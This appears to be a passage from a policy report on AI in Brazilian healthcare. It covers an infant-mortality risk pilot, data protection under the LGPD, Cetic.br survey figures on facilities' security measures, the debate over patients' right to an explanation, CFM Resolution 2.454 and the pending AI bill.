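The interviews cover a state government project, begun in late 2018, to reduce infant deaths. The system searches the register of births for earlier babies similar to a newborn in characteristics such as birth weight, length of pregnancy, number of prenatal visits and any malformations. It then checks the register of deaths to see how many of them died within a year. If 30 of 1,000 similar babies had died, the estimated risk would be 3%. Nursing technicians receive the assessment with advice on care, such as checking the baby's temperature more often or giving vaccines.

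The project was still a pilot. The interviewee reported positive results, awards and help in deciding where to direct resources, but the study gives no figures for deaths before and after the pilot began. A good evaluation would compare similar maternity units with and without the system, and count deaths as well as alerts. It would also separate the effect of the prediction from that of the care advice, which might help every newborn even without AI.

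The same standard applies to Recife, the capital of the northeastern state of Pernambuco. Cetic.br's 2025 survey volume includes an article by Gustavo Magalhães, Homero Cavalcanti and two co-authors on using AI to make the city's public health services more equitable as they digitise. To show that care has become more equitable, a city needs separate results for richer and poorer neighbourhoods, because average care can improve while the gap between them widens.

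## How facilities protect patient data and which rules govern medical AI

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD), Law No. 13,709 of 2018, predates the country's rules for medical AI. It treats health data as sensitive, and a facility may process them only on one of the grounds in Article 11. One ground is consent, and another is care by health professionals and health services, so a laboratory doesn't need a patient's consent each time software analyses a blood test. The care ground fits poorly if the software supplier wants to keep the results to train a product it sells elsewhere. The law also requires organisations to secure personal data, appoint a data protection officer (some small ones are exempt) and report serious incidents to the national data protection authority and the people affected.

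Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) is the provision most relevant to AI. A person may request a review of a decision that affects their interests if it was based solely on automated processing. On request, the organisation must also explain clearly the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade secrecy. If it withholds this information as a trade secret, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The original text required a human to carry out the review, but an amendment removed that requirement before the law came into force.

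Article 20 covers only solely automated decisions, which excludes many decisions in medicine. If software flags a scan and a radiologist writes the report, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 20 probably doesn't apply. It does apply if a program moves a patient down a waiting list and nobody checks. It is less clear whether it applies when a doctor approves every suggestion without looking.

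### Data protection in practice

Among facilities that had used the Internet in the previous twelve months, 42% had an information security policy in 2025, 47% had trained their staff in information security, and 46% had run an internal awareness campaign about the LGPD, according to Cetic.br. Only 30% had a data protection officer, and the same share had a plan for responding to incidents involving personal data. The share with a security policy has barely changed in recent years.

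Basic technical protection is much more common. Antivirus software was used by 84% of facilities and password protection for electronic systems by 83%, but only 42% encrypted their databases. These tools do little to stop a nurse from pasting a patient's history into a chatbot on a personal phone. Preventing that depends on policy and training, which fewer than half of facilities had.

Private facilities were ahead of public ones on every measure for which Cetic.br reports the two separately. Among private facilities, 54% had a security policy and 42% had an incident plan, compared with 28% and 15% of public ones. The next table shows the LGPD measures by type of facility.

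| LGPD measure | Outpatient | Inpatient, up to 50 beds | Large hospitals | SADT | Primary health units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection officer for the facility | 25% | 29% | 49% | 56% | 11% |
| Online channel for people whose data it holds | 26% | 31% | 44% | 51% | 18% |
| Privacy policy on the website of the facility or health secretariat | 30% | 27% | 48% | 42% | 29% |
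| Internal awareness campaign | 42% | 43% | 59% | 69% | 29% |
| Incident response plan | 25% | 32% | 52% | 55% | 14% |

The low figures for primary health units are hard to interpret because a provider hired by the health secretariat usually runs their IT, as in 69% of public facilities overall. The secretariat may have a data protection officer and an incident plan that cover all its units, but a manager asked about the facility could still say it has neither.

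The privacy policy row supports this explanation. It is the only item whose wording explicitly accepts a policy on the secretariat's website, and primary health units come closest to the other types there. They are 13 points behind SADT, compared with 45 points behind on data protection officers. Some of the apparent gap in protection is therefore probably a gap in local administration, though how much is unclear. A central plan is also of limited use if a unit's manager doesn't know it exists.

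Among primary health units, 72% were also integrated into the National Health Data Network (RNDS), the Ministry of Health's platform for exchanging clinical information, compared with 40% of large hospitals and 31% of SADT. Staff at a primary health unit need to be able to easily reach whoever holds its incident plan.

### Do AI users protect data better?

Large hospitals and SADT have the highest reported rates of AI use and also do well on most data protection measures. The published figures can't show whether facilities with AI protect data better, because they give the share of facilities with AI and the share with each measure, but not the share with both.

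Among large hospitals, 31% used AI and 52% had an incident plan. Anywhere from none to all of the hospitals with AI could have had a plan, since the 69% without AI could account for every plan. Security policies were more common, at 72% of large hospitals, so at least 3% of large hospitals had both a policy and AI (31 + 72 − 100), which is only about a tenth of those with AI.

The microdata could help clarify this, since the same managers answered both sets of questions. An analyst should compare AI users with non-users of the same type and public or private status. Otherwise, the result could simply reflect that large private facilities are more likely to have both AI and data protection measures. Cautious facilities might also avoid AI because of privacy concerns, which about half of the large hospitals and SADT without AI gave as a reason for not using it.

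Even a positive result would not show that the measures cover AI. A hospital may have written its incident plan for stolen laptops and ransomware, and have no procedure for patient data that staff have sent to an outside chatbot.

### Should patients have a right to an explanation?

A patient who asks for a review under Article 20 will usually want to know why the system produced its result. In their chapter of NIC.br's 2024 volume on AI in healthcare, Daniel Dourado and Fernando Aith of the University of São Paulo consider how far the law should guarantee an explanation.

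The argument starts with the difference between models that people can read directly and opaque models that someone explains afterwards. A readable model might give patients two points for being over 70, three for low blood pressure and one for fever, and send anyone with at least four points to the front of the queue. A doctor can see that a 72-year-old with low blood pressure qualifies with five points, and can dispute the rule. A neural network that reads X-rays may combine millions of numbers, and nobody can check it in this way. Developers therefore use a second method to explain its output, such as a heat map of the image or a simple model that imitates the network.

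These explanations are only approximations. If the simple model matched the opaque one exactly, the hospital could use the simple one instead. If it matches in 95% of cases, 50 out of 1,000 patients would get an explanation that leads to a different result from the one they received. For the other 950, the two models might still have reached the same result for different reasons.

Such explanations can also mislead. A heat map of a lung scan shows which area influenced the network's result, but not whether the influence came from a tumour or from a mark left by the scanner. A doctor who sees the highlighted area may trust a wrong result more than they would without an explanation.

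Dourado and Aith conclude that the law should require documentation, proof of safety and a comparison with a readable model, rather than an explanation of every opaque decision. The comparison shows how much better the opaque model performs. If, in a test on 1,000 people with a disease, the opaque model finds 920 and the readable one finds 910, a hospital has little reason to accept the opaque one. If the readable model finds only 800, insisting on it would mean missing 120 more people.

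The WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, take a similar position in their regulatory considerations in the same volume. They want developers to document a system throughout its life, state its intended use and validate it on data not used to train it. They also want riskier tools to have stronger clinical evidence and closer monitoring once in use. Many tools would have difficulty meeting this standard. Heimar de Fátima Marin, scientific coordinator of the ICT in Health survey, writes in the prologue that tests on external datasets remain rare and that few studies show any clinical impact.

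But evidence from 1,000 patients is not much help to one patient who thinks the system got her case wrong, because a tool that is safe on average can still make mistakes. The system may have used another person's test result, or an old record that lists her as a non-smoker. She needs some information about her own case to contest the result.

For that, she needs to know which data the system used, what it recommended and how much weight the doctor gave it, and she needs someone to review the case. She doesn't need a reconstruction of the network's calculations. Dourado and Aith are right that after-the-fact explanations are weak, but their safeguards work best alongside this more modest individual right. Decisions made without a professional, such as those of an automated waiting list, are an exception. No doctor can give reasons for them, so there is a good case for requiring a readable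 model unless the developer can show that it performs much worse.

### The rules for doctors

In the statement of reasons for Resolution 2.454, the Federal Council of Medicine (CFM), which regulates the medical profession, recognised a patient's right to an understandable explanation of how AI influenced a medical decision (CFM, 2026). The resolution's definition of explainability concerns how the system itself reached a result, and it applies only "whenever technically possible".

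CFM published the resolution on 27 February 2026, and it took effect 180 days later, on 26 August. It also covers systems that were already in use on that date, a point repeated in AMB's *Inteligência artificial na medicina* (2026), a guide from the Brazilian Medical Association. Doctors must:

- use AI only as support and judge its output critically
- note in the patient's record when AI has supported a medical decision
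- use only systems that comply with Brazilian rules and have adequate data security
- share patient data with AI only when strictly necessary
- respect an informed refusal by the patient
- never leave AI to communicate a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision without human involvement
- report faults and significant risks to the competent authorities

The duty to tell patients about AI is less clear. Article 5 gives them the right to know when AI provides "relevant support" in their care, diagnosis or treatment, while Article 11 requires doctors to disclose and explain any use of AI. A doctor could probably use dictation software without mentioning it under Article 5, but not under Article 11. Either rule would be a change for most of the frontline users interviewed in 2023, who saw no need to tell patients about their tools.

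Doctors remain fully responsible for medical acts they perform with AI, which was also the view of the frontline users. But Article 3 protects doctors from undue liability for failures that are solely the AI system's, if they can show that they used it diligently, critically and ethically. A radiologist who signs off a report that misses an obvious fracture would have trouble relying on this protection. It is much less certain whether the protection would apply if the AI misses a lesion that few radiologists would have seen. The note in the patient's record may be the only evidence of how the doctor used the tool.

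Breaches can lead to professional sanctions and, separately, to civil or criminal liability. The statement of reasons also allows for claims against developers and suppliers.

A medical institution that develops or uses AI must first assess its risk. Low-risk systems include appointment scheduling, supply logistics and chatbots that give general health information. Medium-risk systems support important decisions, but a professional can catch their errors before they do harm. High-risk systems directly influence critical medical decisions or take automated actions with serious clinical consequences, and they need regular audits and continuous monitoring. The resolution also names an "unacceptable" level and refers to an annex for its definition, but the annex defines only the other three.

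The institution's technical director oversees the use of AI. Institutions that adopt their own AI systems must also set up an AI and telemedicine committee under medical leadership. Monitoring must include results for different population groups, so that a hospital can detect, for example, whether a tumour detector works less well for Black patients. A hospital that can't remove a serious bias must stop using the system.

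In *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, the law firm Machado Meyer questions CFM's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI. CFM's rules on the duties of individual doctors are less open to dispute, since regional medical councils already supervise doctors. Nurses answer to a different council, so the nurses interviewed in 2023 who used AI to draft patient records would not face sanctions under CFM's resolution, even though they handled the same kind of data as doctors.

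### Medical software and the AI bill

The federal health regulator, Anvisa, controls medical software as a product. Its Resolution RDC 657 of 2022 covers software intended for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, but not programs used only for a health service's administration or finances. Whether the resolution applies depends on the purpose the maker gives the software. A program sold to detect strokes needs Anvisa's authorisation, while a general chatbot normally doesn't, even if a doctor types a patient's symptoms into it. General chatbots, the most common AI tool in Brazilian healthcare facilities, are therefore largely outside this control, and the main safeguard is the doctor's own duties.

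Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, would create a general law on AI, with duties that depend on a system's level of risk (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). In the Senate's version, AI that assists with diagnosis or medical procedures is high-risk if it could seriously endanger people's physical or mental integrity. Those responsible for such systems would have to assess their impact, document them and arrange human oversight. The people affected could demand an explanation, contest a decision and ask for human review. These rights would go further than Article 20 of the LGPD, but the right to an explanation would face the problem that Dourado and Aith describe.

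The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, and a special committee held 12 public hearings on it between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report. The Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote and wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

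On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). In early December Motta promised a concentrated effort on key bills before the year-end recess (Panho, *As prioridades de Hugo Motta na Câmara até o fim de 2026*, 2026). Any changes the Chamber makes would have to go back to the Senate, so facilities can't yet plan around the Senate's wording.

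### Which duties the survey measures

The survey covers general data protection fairly well, but hardly any of the duties specific to AI.

| Duty | Source | Measured in the 2025 survey? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint a data protection officer | LGPD | Yes |
| Secure patient data | LGPD, CFM | Partly: policies, tools, training and incident plans |
| Review automated decisions on request | LGPD | No, only whether an online channel for requests exists |
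| Tell patients about AI | CFM | No |
| Note AI support in the patient's record | CFM | No |
| Assess the risk of each AI system | CFM | No |
| Monitor AI results for bias | CFM | No |
| Use authorised medical software where required | Anvisa, CFM | No |

Cetic.br finished its interviews in November 2025, three months before CFM published the resolution, so the 2025 results can't show compliance with it. They could serve as a baseline only for data security.

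Future editions of the survey could ask managers whether the facility has assessed the risk of its AI systems and who oversees them. Managers are less likely to know how often doctors mention AI to patients or note it in medical records, so those questions belong in the questionnaire for doctors and nurses.
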